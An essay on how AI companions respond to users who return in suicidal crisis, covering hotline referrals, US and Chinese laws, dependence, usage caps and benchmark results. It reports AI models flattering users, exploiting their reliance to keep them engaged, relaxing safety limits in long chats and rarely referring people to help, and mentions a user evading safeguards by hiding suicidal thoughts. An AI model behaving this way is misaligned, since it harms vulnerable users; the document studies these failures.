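Longer replies also scored higher. The top model typically wrote 747 words, against the median model's 320, and it fell from first place to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. Distress can make it harder to take in new information, according to research cited in *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025). Someone in crisis may therefore never reach the phone number in a 747-word reply.

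Some omissions may reflect a defensible judgement. Rein and colleagues later showed most of the models their own replies next to ones that included what was missing. For missing resource actions, 39% of the models' written explanations defended leaving the action out. The researchers consider who was right a clinical question that their test can't answer.

Most of the longer conversations had three messages from the user, and none continued on another day. The researchers also released 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one Google model fail. It failed at least once in 18 of them, and ten involved emotional dependency. These conversations show that such failures can happen, but not how common they are in ordinary use, because the testers were trying to cause them.

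### Explicit and indirect signs

Other tests suggest that chatbots have become better at referring people who say plainly that they are suicidal. In an earlier study by the research organisation RAND, ChatGPT kept giving an outdated hotline number instead of 988 (PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*). By August 2026, the research group Transluce had found that chatbots were improving at identifying suicide risk (Axios' *Study* (2026)). They improved most in clear, direct crises, where ChatGPT and similar chatbots more consistently pointed users to friends, family or outside support (Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*).

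AI models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than cases with less direct signs when the company Mpathic tested them in 300 role plays, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Clinicians designed the role plays, which ran 10 to 15 turns each.

This could be a particular problem with returning users. A person who described their suicidal thoughts in full on Monday may write only "it's the same again" on Thursday. A counsellor who remembered Monday's conversation would understand, but a chatbot that has no memory of it, or doesn't connect the two, might treat the message as a vague complaint.

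A referral can also sound like a dismissal. In one study that Saltz and Leibowicz describe, few of six leading models consistently kept the conversation open after a user disclosed a crisis. In another, as signs of suicide risk increased, a model became less likely to invite the user to keep talking, which is the opposite of what clinicians recommend.

### Do people use the referral?

No company seems to have published figures on how many users tap a crisis link, how many of them reach a counsellor, or whether they feel better afterwards. According to Voss, Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line says it's unclear who follows through on a referral and whether the handoff works.

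The missing figures matter to helplines as well as to users. Each week, 1.2 million people may talk to ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intent. If 1% of them then called a helpline, that would be 12,000 calls a week, spread over many countries. Google has promised crisis helplines worldwide $30 million over three years, which may help them cope.

Interviews with users have revealed more about why people turn to AI than about how a repeated hotline message feels. In studies that Pendse and colleagues cite, people mostly turned to chatbots when they were in intense distress and couldn't find or afford other support. Saltz and Leibowicz add that some people don't know that helplines exist, while others avoid them because they fear the police or being kept in hospital against their will. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists the difficulty that some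 users prefer talking to AI and don't want a handoff.

A hotline number is most useful to someone who has never heard of the hotline. The hotline is free, so it may also help someone who can't afford therapy. Showing the number, even repeatedly, won't ease a person's fear that calling could bring the police.

The closest evidence on repetition comes from people who texted human crisis services. Some resented getting the same scripted advice each time. AI users may react the same way, and some may learn to avoid saying whatever triggers a hotline message. Saltz and Leibowicz mention a writer who hid his suicidal thoughts from a chatbot to get around its safeguards. A hotline message that leads people to hide suicidal thoughts would do more harm than one they ignore.

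Pendse and colleagues think part of the problem is that users get little explanation of why a chatbot responds as it does. They propose telling people early on what kinds of conversation will trigger a fixed response. They also suggest advance directives, which would let people decide while they are well how the chatbot should respond to them in a crisis.

Without taking help away from anyone, companies could test whether repeating a crisis line's number helps. They could keep a crisis button on the screen for every user who mentions suicide, and randomly vary whether the reply also repeats the number in words for users who have already declined it and whose risk hasn't visibly changed. Button taps alone would be a poor measure, because someone might call the next day from another phone. Companies should also look at whether people stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and ask those who agree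 to a follow-up how they are doing.

### Is a tenth referral worth giving?

Helpline research gives good reason to doubt that referring someone to other help will work. Many frequent callers already have a doctor or therapist, reject what counsellors suggest or have had other services turn them away. Many people in lasting distress need regular or long-term therapy, and OpenAI's help page says a crisis line may not be the best option for someone who wants that.

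A referral can also fail if Samaritans has restricted the user's number, because the user would tap the link and hear a recorded message. The companion won't know about the restriction unless the user mentions it, so it should ask what happened when they last called.

But risk changes from day to day. Someone may ignore the number nine times and need it on the tenth night, and neither the companion nor the user can reliably tell in advance which night that will be. Among 1.2 million people a week, even a 2% failure rate would mean that chatbots offered 24,000 people no route to help. Leaving out the number could lead to a death, while including it usually causes only a moment's irritation.

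I find this a convincing reason to keep the number available, but the chatbot doesn't have to recite it instead of answering. As Gemini's panel shows, the crisis link can stay on the screen while the reply responds to what the person has written. People may stop noticing a permanent link, so the reply should mention it again when something has changed, for example if the person now has a plan, feels less able to stay safe or has just lost someone.

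The words of the reply could then suggest help that fits what the user has already said.

| What the user has said | A more useful redirection |
|---|---|
| Their therapist doesn't know they are suicidal | An offer to help write a message to the therapist |
| A helpline has restricted their calls | A different helpline for tonight, and the first line's support team later |
| They fear that a call will bring the police | What that line's policy is on contacting emergency services |
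| They are lonely but not suicidal | A warmline or regular peer support |
| They are injured or may act soon | Emergency services now, whatever they have declined before |

Nobody appears to have tested these choices with AI users. They also depend on correct local information, because a companion could be badly wrong if it promises someone that a helpline will never call the police.

### What do US laws require?

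California's SB 243 is one of the first laws on companion chatbots. It was among the bills listed as signed by the Office of the Governor of California (2025) in October 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, sets out its main duties:

- A company can't let a companion chatbot engage with users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the protocol must include a notice that refers them to a crisis service.
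- The company has to publish details of the protocol on its website.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours during a continuing conversation to take a break, and that the chatbot isn't human.
- From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, without identifying users.
- People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

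The committee considers that general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can count as companions, but a cable and broadband trade group told it that California's definition was too broad and recommended New York's. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted from state rules. An exemption for general chatbots would leave out products that many people in distress use.

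Companion chatbot laws were in force in New York, California and Hawaii by September, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). Nine more take effect in 2027, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. The laws commonly require crisis protocols and notices that the user is talking to an AI, but they differ in their details and in the products they cover. By late October, Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counted twelve companion laws in eleven states that require crisis referrals, so the total depends on which laws are included. More may follow, since state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

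### Do these laws fit the tenth conversation?

SB 243 works well the first time a user mentions suicide, because the user learns where to get help. The duties in the committee's summary are the same in the tenth conversation, and they don't include finding out whether the referral worked. The law lets companies do more. But if courts treat each missing notice as a separate violation, the safest course for a company is to show the notice every time and do nothing more.

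The reminder rule works even less well for repeated use. A teenager who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every night probably never reaches the three-hour mark, while someone who spends one Sunday on a role-playing story does.

The later bill, AB 1988, would treat a repeated crisis differently. In the version the committee analysed in April 2026, a user's first credible statement of intent or desire to harm themselves or others would bring a warning and links to 988. A second such statement within 72 hours would stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do. The moderator could end the pause, close the account, or notify a contact or the authorities. The company could not describe the pause as a punishment. By 21 May the bill had reached the state Senate, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

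The bill's supporters want to interrupt rumination and get the person to a human. Human review is the best part of the proposal, because a reviewer could notice that someone's danger is growing. But the pause would begin just after a user had said, for the second time in three days, that they might harm themselves, so to the user it would work as a call limit. The committee's summary gives no deadline for the review. If each review took ten minutes, 10,000 pauses a week would need about 42 full-time reviewers, and people would wait longer whenever the company had too few.

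The first warning has to explain the rule, so users would also know that they could keep talking by not mentioning suicide again for 72 hours. Legislators could keep the review but drop the pause, so the companion keeps talking, with the crisis link on the screen, until the reviewer joins.

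## Should an AI companion limit use or discourage dependence?

Companies should rarely cap how long an adult can talk to an AI companion. Helplines limit calls mainly because other people are waiting, but chatbot users hardly keep each other waiting. Dependence is a more serious worry with AI, but it is a better reason to change how the companion behaves than to shut the user out. No published study seems to show whether break reminders, time caps or gradual reductions in use help people who use AI companions.

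### Which of the helplines' reasons still apply?

Helplines limit calls to free up time for other callers, to spare their staff and to keep callers from becoming dependent.

Scarcity matters little with AI, although companies do ration computing power because it costs money. In March 2026, OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking continue on a smaller model, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This is much gentler than a recorded message from Samaritans, because the conversation continues. But a smaller model may handle a crisis less well, so companies should exempt crisis conversations from limits that exist to save money. OpenAI had already moved towards this in 2025, when it began sending conversations that showed acute distress to models it considered better at handling them.

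Staff strain is also a weak reason to limit use. A companion doesn't get tired. Reviewing worrying chats does tire staff, but a cap on chat time is an indirect way to protect them, because someone who spends three hours a night talking about recipes and puppy names gives them nothing to review.

The remaining reason to limit use of an AI companion is dependence, so a limit has to benefit the user. Someone who spends two hours a night with a companion has 60 fewer hours a month for sleep or friends, although they might otherwise have spent that time watching television.

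Users will probably become more dependent on a companion than on a helpline, because a companion answers at once, at any hour, and may remember what they said last week. It may also be sycophantic, the word Anthropic uses for some AI models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. A counsellor whose suggestions a caller keeps rejecting may still try another, while a sycophantic companion would probably give up and agree that nothing can help.

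Companies that sell AI companions can also have a financial incentive not to discourage dependence. A company that charges a monthly subscription gains when a user feels unable to cancel, even if each extra message slightly raises its computing costs. By contrast, a helpline that relies on volunteers gains time when a frequent caller rings less.

Distress can change a person's sense of time and make them more likely to act out of habit, according to research that Pendse and colleagues cite. Someone who opens the app because they feel terrible may therefore stay longer than they meant to and come back without really deciding to.

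Most patients in the French hotline trial never called, even though they had round-the-clock access. This is only weak reassurance about unlimited access to AI companions, because people are much less afraid of disturbing a chatbot than a person.

### What do developers say they want?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version accepts that some people see ChatGPT as a companion, but it prohibits any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build products on its models can switch it off. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and its summary of the changes mentions new guidance on relationships with teenagers but no change to this rule for adults.

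The examples show which responses OpenAI considers appropriate. If a user feels lonely, the model should offer to talk and ask what would help. It shouldn't say it wishes it could hold them or that they are special to it. If a user is developing romantic feelings for it, the model can reply that this is fine as long as the feelings don't damage their relationships or make them withdraw from what matters to them. If a user wants to stop talking to all their friends, the model should suggest that the user tell their friends how they feel.

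OpenAI discourages exclusive attachment but doesn't define how much use is too much. It also tells the model to "never change or quit the conversation" when a user is discussing their mental health. A timer that closed the chat during such a discussion would end the conversation, which OpenAI forbids the model to do.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising replies for users' benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". This is difficult to apply because OpenAI has to judge which hours of chat were good for the user, and it sees only the chat. Anthropic doesn't design Claude for emotional support and connection, but it also wants to avoid AI that exploits people's emotions to increase engagement or revenue.

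A model can pick up habits that keep people talking even if nobody planned them. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which give the user a reason to send one more message. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour explains that a model's behaviour comes partly from deliberate choices and partly from how those choices generalise, sometimes in ways nobody intended. Even a company with good intentions therefore has to check what its model does.

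OpenAI has tested how its models handle emotional reliance, which it treats as a concern when someone shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. In October 2025 it tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this kind. Its automated graders rated 97% of the replies as meeting its standards, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who read replies to 507 such conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model.

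The automated result implies that undesirable replies fell by 94%, from 50% to 3%, a much bigger improvement than the clinicians found. The two tests used different older models for comparison, so the difference in results may not mean much. Clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time across the three kinds of sensitive conversation OpenAI studied, so there is no settled view of what a good reply looks like.

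Both tests grade only the reply, not what the user does next. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user likes talking to AI more than to real people. The model answers that it is there to add to the good things people give the user, not replace them, then asks what makes these conversations feel easier. That question could help the user work out what is going wrong with other people, or it could start another hour of chatting. To find out which, OpenAI would have to learn whether such users see more of other people in the following weeks.

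### China's rules on emotional dependence

China directly regulates dependence on AI companions. In late December 2025, it published draft rules that targeted addiction and other psychological harms. Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe this as a significant expansion beyond China's early focus on controlling online content. Five government agencies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July.

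Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them article by article. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. For adults, the main duties concerning dependence are these:

- A company must not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage their real relationships.
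- It must not design a service to replace real social contact.
- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, it must remind them with a pop-up that the content comes from an AI, and show how long they have been using the service after every two hours in a row.
- It must make leaving easy, stop promptly when the user asks, and not hold them back by carrying on the conversation.
- It must give notice before it closes a service.

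Most of these duties restrict the company without restricting the user. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported that platforms must limit excessive use, but Latham & Watkins describe only reminders for adults, who can presumably dismiss them and keep talking. The slightly firmer draft would have made companies prompt users to take a break after two hours (Mayer Brown, 2026), whereas the final rules require a reminder of the time spent.

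The two-hour reminder, like California's three-hour reminder for minors, misses steady reliance, such as 90 minutes with a companion every night. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, the duty also begins only once the user shows signs of excessive dependence, so the company must first recognise those signs.

The exemptions may matter even more. The rules exclude work assistants, question-and-answer tools and other services without continuing emotional interaction, so a general chatbot that people mostly use for work could be exempt even though some users confide in it every night.

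China's rule requires the company to step in if a user's life seems to be in danger and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact, whose details it collects through the service agreement. ChatGPT's trusted contact feature is optional, so the Chinese rule reaches people who would never have turned such a feature on. But it could also lead them to keep suicidal thoughts to themselves.

The usual fine for a serious violation is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), but it can reach 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers people's life or health and causes harm. For a company with a million registered users, a 100,000-yuan fine comes to 1.5 cents per user. Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a far greater threat. After less than five months, nobody seems to have evaluated whether the rules have reduced dependence.

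### Do reminders, caps and tapering work?

OpenAI has added gentle reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, and several US states require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. No one seems to have published a trial of how these tools affect companion users. The table shows whom each tool could plausibly help and whom it could fail.

| Tool | Could help someone who... | Could fail someone who... |
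|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | has lost track of time | uses the companion for an hour or so every night |
| Reminder that the companion is an AI | has come to believe it is conscious | chose it because it isn't a person |
| Session cap | wants to stop but keeps losing sleep | is in crisis when the time runs out |
| Tapering | has other support to move towards | has no other support |
| Prompt to contact other people | has neglected their friends | has nobody to contact |

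Break reminders are easy to add, and they make some sense if distress distorts people's sense of time. But users may stop noticing a message that appears every night.

Telling users that a companion isn't human probably matters to only a few. Pendse and colleagues cite cases of people who came to see a chatbot as sentient and grew distressed about its welfare. A clear statement might help someone who is starting to think this way. But many people choose AI because they can't burden it or feel judged by it, so reminding them that it's a machine only repeats what drew them to it.

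A cap would certainly reduce the time people spend in one app, but that doesn't show that it helps them, just as a drop in calls doesn't show that a helpline's limit has helped a caller. Switching services is also much easier with AI than with helplines. A person whose companion closes at midnight can open a different one within a minute, perhaps one with weaker safeguards, and the first company would count this as a success. Pendse and colleagues cite research showing that each extra barrier to mental health care leads more people to drop out. If a companion helps some of its users, a cap will drive some of them away too.

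Tapering is more promising, at least on the helpline evidence. Participants in Lifeline Australia's trial of planned calls made half as many calls themselves, while the line stayed open to them. A companion could do something similar by agreeing with the user on a regular time to talk, say half an hour after dinner, and bringing up unfinished subjects then. It would still answer at other times. But the Lifeline trial was small, and its participants had a particular person to look forward to talking to.

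Any of these tools also needs a rule for when to use it. Nguyen and colleagues argue against relying on intensity alone, because somebody would then have to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much. They recommend responding when signs of overreliance recur and combine. This fits the one-year survey in which people's reasons for using AI predicted problems better than how often they used it. It also accounts for replies that are harmless once but can do harm when repeated. For example, sympathising with someone who feels let down by a friend is kind, but doing so every night for a month might encourage them to give up on their friends.

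Software may be able to spot some of these signs. Nguyen and colleagues found that AI models with publicly available weights detected 12 of their 14 overreliance behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up, though the results for the rarer behaviours are uncertain. The test included few long relationships. Of the 63 donors whose chats had usable timestamps, half had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less. Although the software can recognise a worrying message, nobody has shown that it can recognise dependence that builds up over a year.

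*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma that also applies to companions. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. A companion company can avoid this dilemma fairly easily by starting with mild tools that it can withdraw and assigning them at random. Minutes in the app would be a poor main outcome, so the company should ask users, for at least three months, about their sleep, distress, time with other people and use of other chatbots.

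### What happens when a companion disappears?

Companies have taken companions away altogether, which is harsher than capping their use. In a study that Nguyen and colleagues cite, users of the companion app Soulmate described its shutting down as losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. The study shows that losing a companion can hurt, but it doesn't establish how many of Soulmate's users felt this way.

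General-purpose chatbots change more often than companion apps shut down. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. In May, it gave 90 days' notice for another model, o3, and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. Anyone attached to GPT-4o's manner had less time to adjust than people who used o3 for work.

The removal may also have made ChatGPT safer. In the clinicians' comparison, GPT-4o gave more undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users than the updated GPT-5 did. People are likely to miss a model that too readily deepens their attachment, so removing it can protect some users and hurt others, which is a reason to retire it slowly.

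A replacement model doesn't entirely solve the problem. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March, existing conversations continued automatically on a newer model. This is ideal for somebody who wants help with a spreadsheet, but to somebody who has confided in the old model for months, it may feel like a helpline passing their notes to a stranger.

People who lose an AI companion may grieve for it without having been dependent on it, just as people grieve for friends who were good for them. But their grief is a reason why a company shouldn't suddenly cap use for people who already rely on its companion, since to them the cap would be a smaller version of the same loss.

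A company that has to end or greatly change a companion could do several things to soften the blow:

- Give at least three months' notice, as OpenAI roughly did with o3.
- Let users keep a copy of their conversations, which China's rules already require.
- Let the old and new versions run side by side, much as a helpline might introduce a second counsellor before the first one leaves.
- Put extra human support in place for users who have recently talked about suicide.

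According to Latham & Watkins' summary, China requires companies to give notice when they end a service. The summary doesn't mention a change of model or personality, which may matter just as much to the user.

Companions should also avoid promising to stay. In OpenAI's example reply to the user who prefers AI to people, the model says it can be there anytime. OpenAI published that reply in October 2025 to show improvements to GPT-5, then removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT less than four months later.

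### Who should decide for an adult?

Nobody limits how many hours an adult may spend on novels, television or prayer, though many people turn to these because they are lonely. Nguyen and colleagues accept that attachment or affection towards an AI can be meaningful without harming a person's well-being or independence. Some users would otherwise spend the evening alone, and closing the chat at midnight doesn't give them a friend to call instead.

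This argument assumes that the wish to return is the user's own, but the product may have helped create it. Unlike a novel, a companion can adapt to keep a particular person from leaving. It can flatter, hint that it has something to tell, or respond to "goodnight" with another question. Nguyen and colleagues cite work suggesting that some systems exploit users' reliance through coercion and control to keep them engaged. Someone who stays because of such tactics hasn't simply chosen a source of comfort.

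Influence alone can't be the objection to AI companions, because friends also affect how much we want to see them. But friends get tired, want to talk about their own problems and tell us to go to bed. An AI companion has such limits only if its developer builds them in, and the developer may earn more by leaving them out.

A company can address much of this by restricting itself first, without deciding how its users should live. It could remove teaser phrases, emotional appeals when the user tries to leave, and notifications that imply the companion is lonely. Removing these for a random half of users would also provide some evidence about the autonomy argument. If those users then spent less time with the companion and felt no worse, they would have lost nothing they valued. If their hours stayed the same, they would more likely be coming for the conversation itself, and the company would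 have less reason to interfere.

This approach has a limit, because warmth and memory also bring people back and are probably much of what helps. A cold companion that forgot everything would encourage less dependence, but people in distress would have to retell their story every night, which frequent callers to helplines dislike.

The next step is to let users set their own limits, by extending the advance directives that Pendse and colleagues suggest for crises. Many people first use a chatbot for something else, such as programming help, so a company could offer this choice when they start using it for support. On a calm day, users could ask the companion to mention the time if they are still talking after 1 a.m., or to ask each week whether they have seen anyone. They should be able to change these settings, and no setting should cut off a conversation about suicide.

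Some people will refuse every limit while they lose sleep, work and friends. The companion can still tell them what it has noticed, for example that they have mentioned cancelling plans three times this month, and ask whether they are happy with that. This respects them more than a usage cap does. A company would need evidence that caps help people before imposing one on an adult for their own good, and companies don't have that evidence yet.

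### Children and teenagers

The argument from autonomy is weaker for minors, because adults already decide many things for children and a 13-year-old has less experience to draw on when judging a relationship with a machine. Teenagers use chatbots for comfort about as often as adults do. In US survey results that Nguyen and colleagues cite, 12% of teenagers had used them for emotional support or advice.

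Nguyen and colleagues also describe the case of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. His mother alleged in a lawsuit against Character.AI's developer that he had become deeply attached to one of its characters, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrawn from his life offline. These are allegations, and one case can't show how often such attachments form or what they lead to. But a company has no good reason to offer a child the kind of relationship she described, even if an adult might be free to choose it.

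China bans companies from providing virtual partners or virtual family members to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use other AI companion services. Companies must try to identify minors and put them in a mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents can receive safety alerts, see a summary of their child's use and block particular characters.

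OpenAI relies more on how the model behaves. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), it announced principles under which ChatGPT should refuse sexual or violent role-play with users aged 13 to 17 and encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. ChatGPT should also make clear that AI can't replace care from people.

The ban on virtual partners is the easiest of these measures to defend, because it removes the most exclusive kind of attachment and still lets teenagers ask for help. Parental summaries are harder to judge. They could alert a parent to a child who is withdrawing from everyone, but a teenager who feels ashamed or fears a parent may stop confiding in the companion without turning to anyone else. Summaries that show hours of use but not what the child wrote would reduce this risk, and a separate alert could cover serious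 danger.

The case for time limits is stronger for minors than for adults, if only because children need sleep and their schoolwork suffers without it. But there is just as little evidence that limits reduce dependence in minors. A limit should work differently for a teenager in distress. When the time is up, the app could end games and role-play but keep answering a teenager who is frightened or suicidal until another person is there to help.

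## What should an AI companion do when the same crisis comes back?

An AI companion should ask about suicide each time, use what it remembers to notice any change, and bring in a human when the risk rises. No one seems to have tested this combination, or how any system treats a user who returns in crisis night after night. The closest tests simulate one long conversation, or a crisis that the user brings up again a few times. Current systems differ widely in these tests, and some recognise a crisis but still respond badly.

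### How do current systems respond as a crisis deepens?

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six invented people in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The person had suicidal thoughts in every conversation and a suicide plan in half of them. The researchers used the public versions of the companion apps, so the results include whatever each company adds to its underlying model. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs or taking the place of professional care.

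| System (May to July 2026) | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The exact figures deserve some caution because GPT-5.4 may give higher marks to a model from its own company, and the six experts who reviewed the marking scheme rated its definitions, not the marks. But marking alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 10% and 92.5%.

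Some systems did worse when the person had a plan and was therefore in greater danger. With Grok, the share of conversations with five or more harmful behaviours rose from 65% without a plan to 100% with one. With GPT-5.5, it fell from 23% to 10%. The Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations without a plan, but in only 17% to 28% of those with one.

Recognising the risk wasn't enough either. Grok recognised it in 85% of conversations, but a similar share contained repeated harmful behaviour. The companion apps often listened without judging, but they rarely referred users to crisis help (5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots).

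Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, found a similar gap between recognising distress and acting on it. They simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns with six models. The user began with ordinary chat, became more distressed, and in the last four turns disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or thoughts of harming others. In half the conversations the user also held a delusion, for example that the AI was sentient.

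When the researchers asked the models to rate the user's distress in those last turns, the ratings were almost the same with and without a delusion. Yet OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, pointed the user to support at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion and 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite, pointing users with a delusion to support more often than users without one.

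In the delusional conversations, models that had gone along with the user's beliefs for longer were less likely to suggest help (a correlation of −0.44). A milder version of this could happen with a returning user. If someone tells a companion every night for a month that nobody else understands them, and it agrees every time, suggesting that they call somebody once they are in danger would contradict what it has been saying. This is a guess based on 16-turn conversations, though, and the correlation may have other causes.

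*Remembering Is Not Enough*, by Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), comes closest to testing a returning crisis. They built simulated users from the donated chats of 22 people and ran 14,256 simulated histories of 60 sessions each. The assistant was Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, with a memory of earlier sessions. Halfway through, two-thirds of the simulated users had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety, and half of them brought it up again one to three times.

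The researchers, working with three mental health professionals, judged whether advice came at the right time. Urging long-term therapy on someone who needs to get through the next hour would be premature, and offering breathing exercises to someone asking for a therapist would lag behind their needs. Excluding moments of acute crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice in crisis conversations was premature, compared with 2.3% in calm stretches of the same histories.

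Premature advice was most common, at 18.4%, when a user returned upset and then withdrew. Many frequent helpline callers are in a similar position, with problems that don't change and no wish for another suggestion.

The assistant gave plainly bad advice in about 2% of sessions. More often, it left out something clinicians expected, usually following up or planning the next steps. Among users who brought the crisis up again, it made such omissions in 31% of sessions about suicidal thoughts, 38% about self-harm and 67% about anxiety. Saltz and Leibowicz reach a similar conclusion from earlier studies, in which chatbots acknowledged risk and gave out hotline numbers but fell short on continuing support.

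Min and colleagues also scripted users who claimed to be fine while still showing distress. The assistant timed its advice better for them than for any other users, but the score doesn't show whether it detected their distress. The study tested one assistant, relied on AI judges and included at most four crisis conversations per user.

### Do safeguards weaken in long chats?

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

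Edwards (2025) reports in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* that OpenAI published this after news of a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide following extensive interactions with ChatGPT. The claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* about ChatGPT's role are allegations, and OpenAI's general statement about long chats doesn't establish what happened in Adam's.

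OpenAI has since reported large improvements. In October 2025, it said the updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations, according to the technology site The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% in tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations.

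A rate above 95% can't rise by half, so the later tests must have been harder or measured something else. OpenAI doesn't give the starting level, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 40% to 60%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further gains in conversations where typically no single message reveals the danger.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply to 99.3% of single messages that posed a potential risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer simulated conversations about the same subjects, it responded appropriately throughout in only 60%, give or take 14 points. The figure was 94% on Anthropic's own site, because the model there also receives a system prompt, which is instructions a company adds before the user's first message.

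The fall from 99.3% to 60% doesn't prove that the model gets worse as a chat goes on, because a longer conversation also gives it more chances to make a mistake. If every reply had the same 97.5% chance of being appropriate, a model would get through 20 replies without a mistake about 60% of the time. The two tests also use different grading.

Anthropic's reviewers found more direct evidence of weakening. Across several kinds of harmful request, the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, it also sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. Returning users are especially likely to have had such experiences.

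The system prompt matters for companion apps that run on another company's model, because an app built on Claude without similar instructions could perform closer to 60% than to 94%. Its developer should test the finished app over long conversations, because testing only first replies would miss much of the problem. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, includes 229 conversations in which the first reply was fine but one of the next few broke the benchmark's rules.

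### What does memory change?

A language model doesn't remember earlier chats on its own. *PersistBench* (2026) explains that the system usually saves short statements about the user and adds them to the text the model receives in each new chat. Without this memory, the companion can't tell that a crisis has happened before or that tonight is worse than last week.

A companion with memory can bring back a safety plan and ask how it went. What it stores makes a big difference. *MACBT* (2026) tested a system that supports cognitive behavioural therapy and scored continuity between sessions from 0 to 3. The score was 0.87 without memory, 1.48 with a general summary of earlier sessions, and 2.38 with structured records of the person's unhelpful thinking patterns and which techniques had worked. These scores rate the sessions and don't measure anyone's health.

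When a user repeatedly returns in distress, a useful record would include their latest answers to questions about suicide, their warning signs, what they have tried, and which kinds of help they have turned down and why.

Memory could also lead a model to treat suicidal talk as routine. If the system saves the note "often mentions suicidal thoughts, usually calmer after talking", the model would read it every night, even when it is no longer true. Some 988 staff made the mistake of treating suicidal talk as routine with a caller they thought they knew. No published test seems to have measured whether models do the same.

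*PersistBench* covers two other dangers of memory. A model can bring up memories in unrelated conversations, so that someone who asks for a soup recipe gets a remark about last night's suicidal thoughts. Memories can also make a model more likely to agree with the user.

Stored notes can also be wrong. ChatGPT now carries short "safety summaries" between conversations when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's evaluations, these scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A companion that wrongly records that someone has no plan could repeat the error for weeks.

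OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and separates them from ordinary personalisation, which reduces the leaks and the privacy risk. But in its announcement, OpenAI doesn't give the time limit or say whether users can read, correct or delete the summaries.

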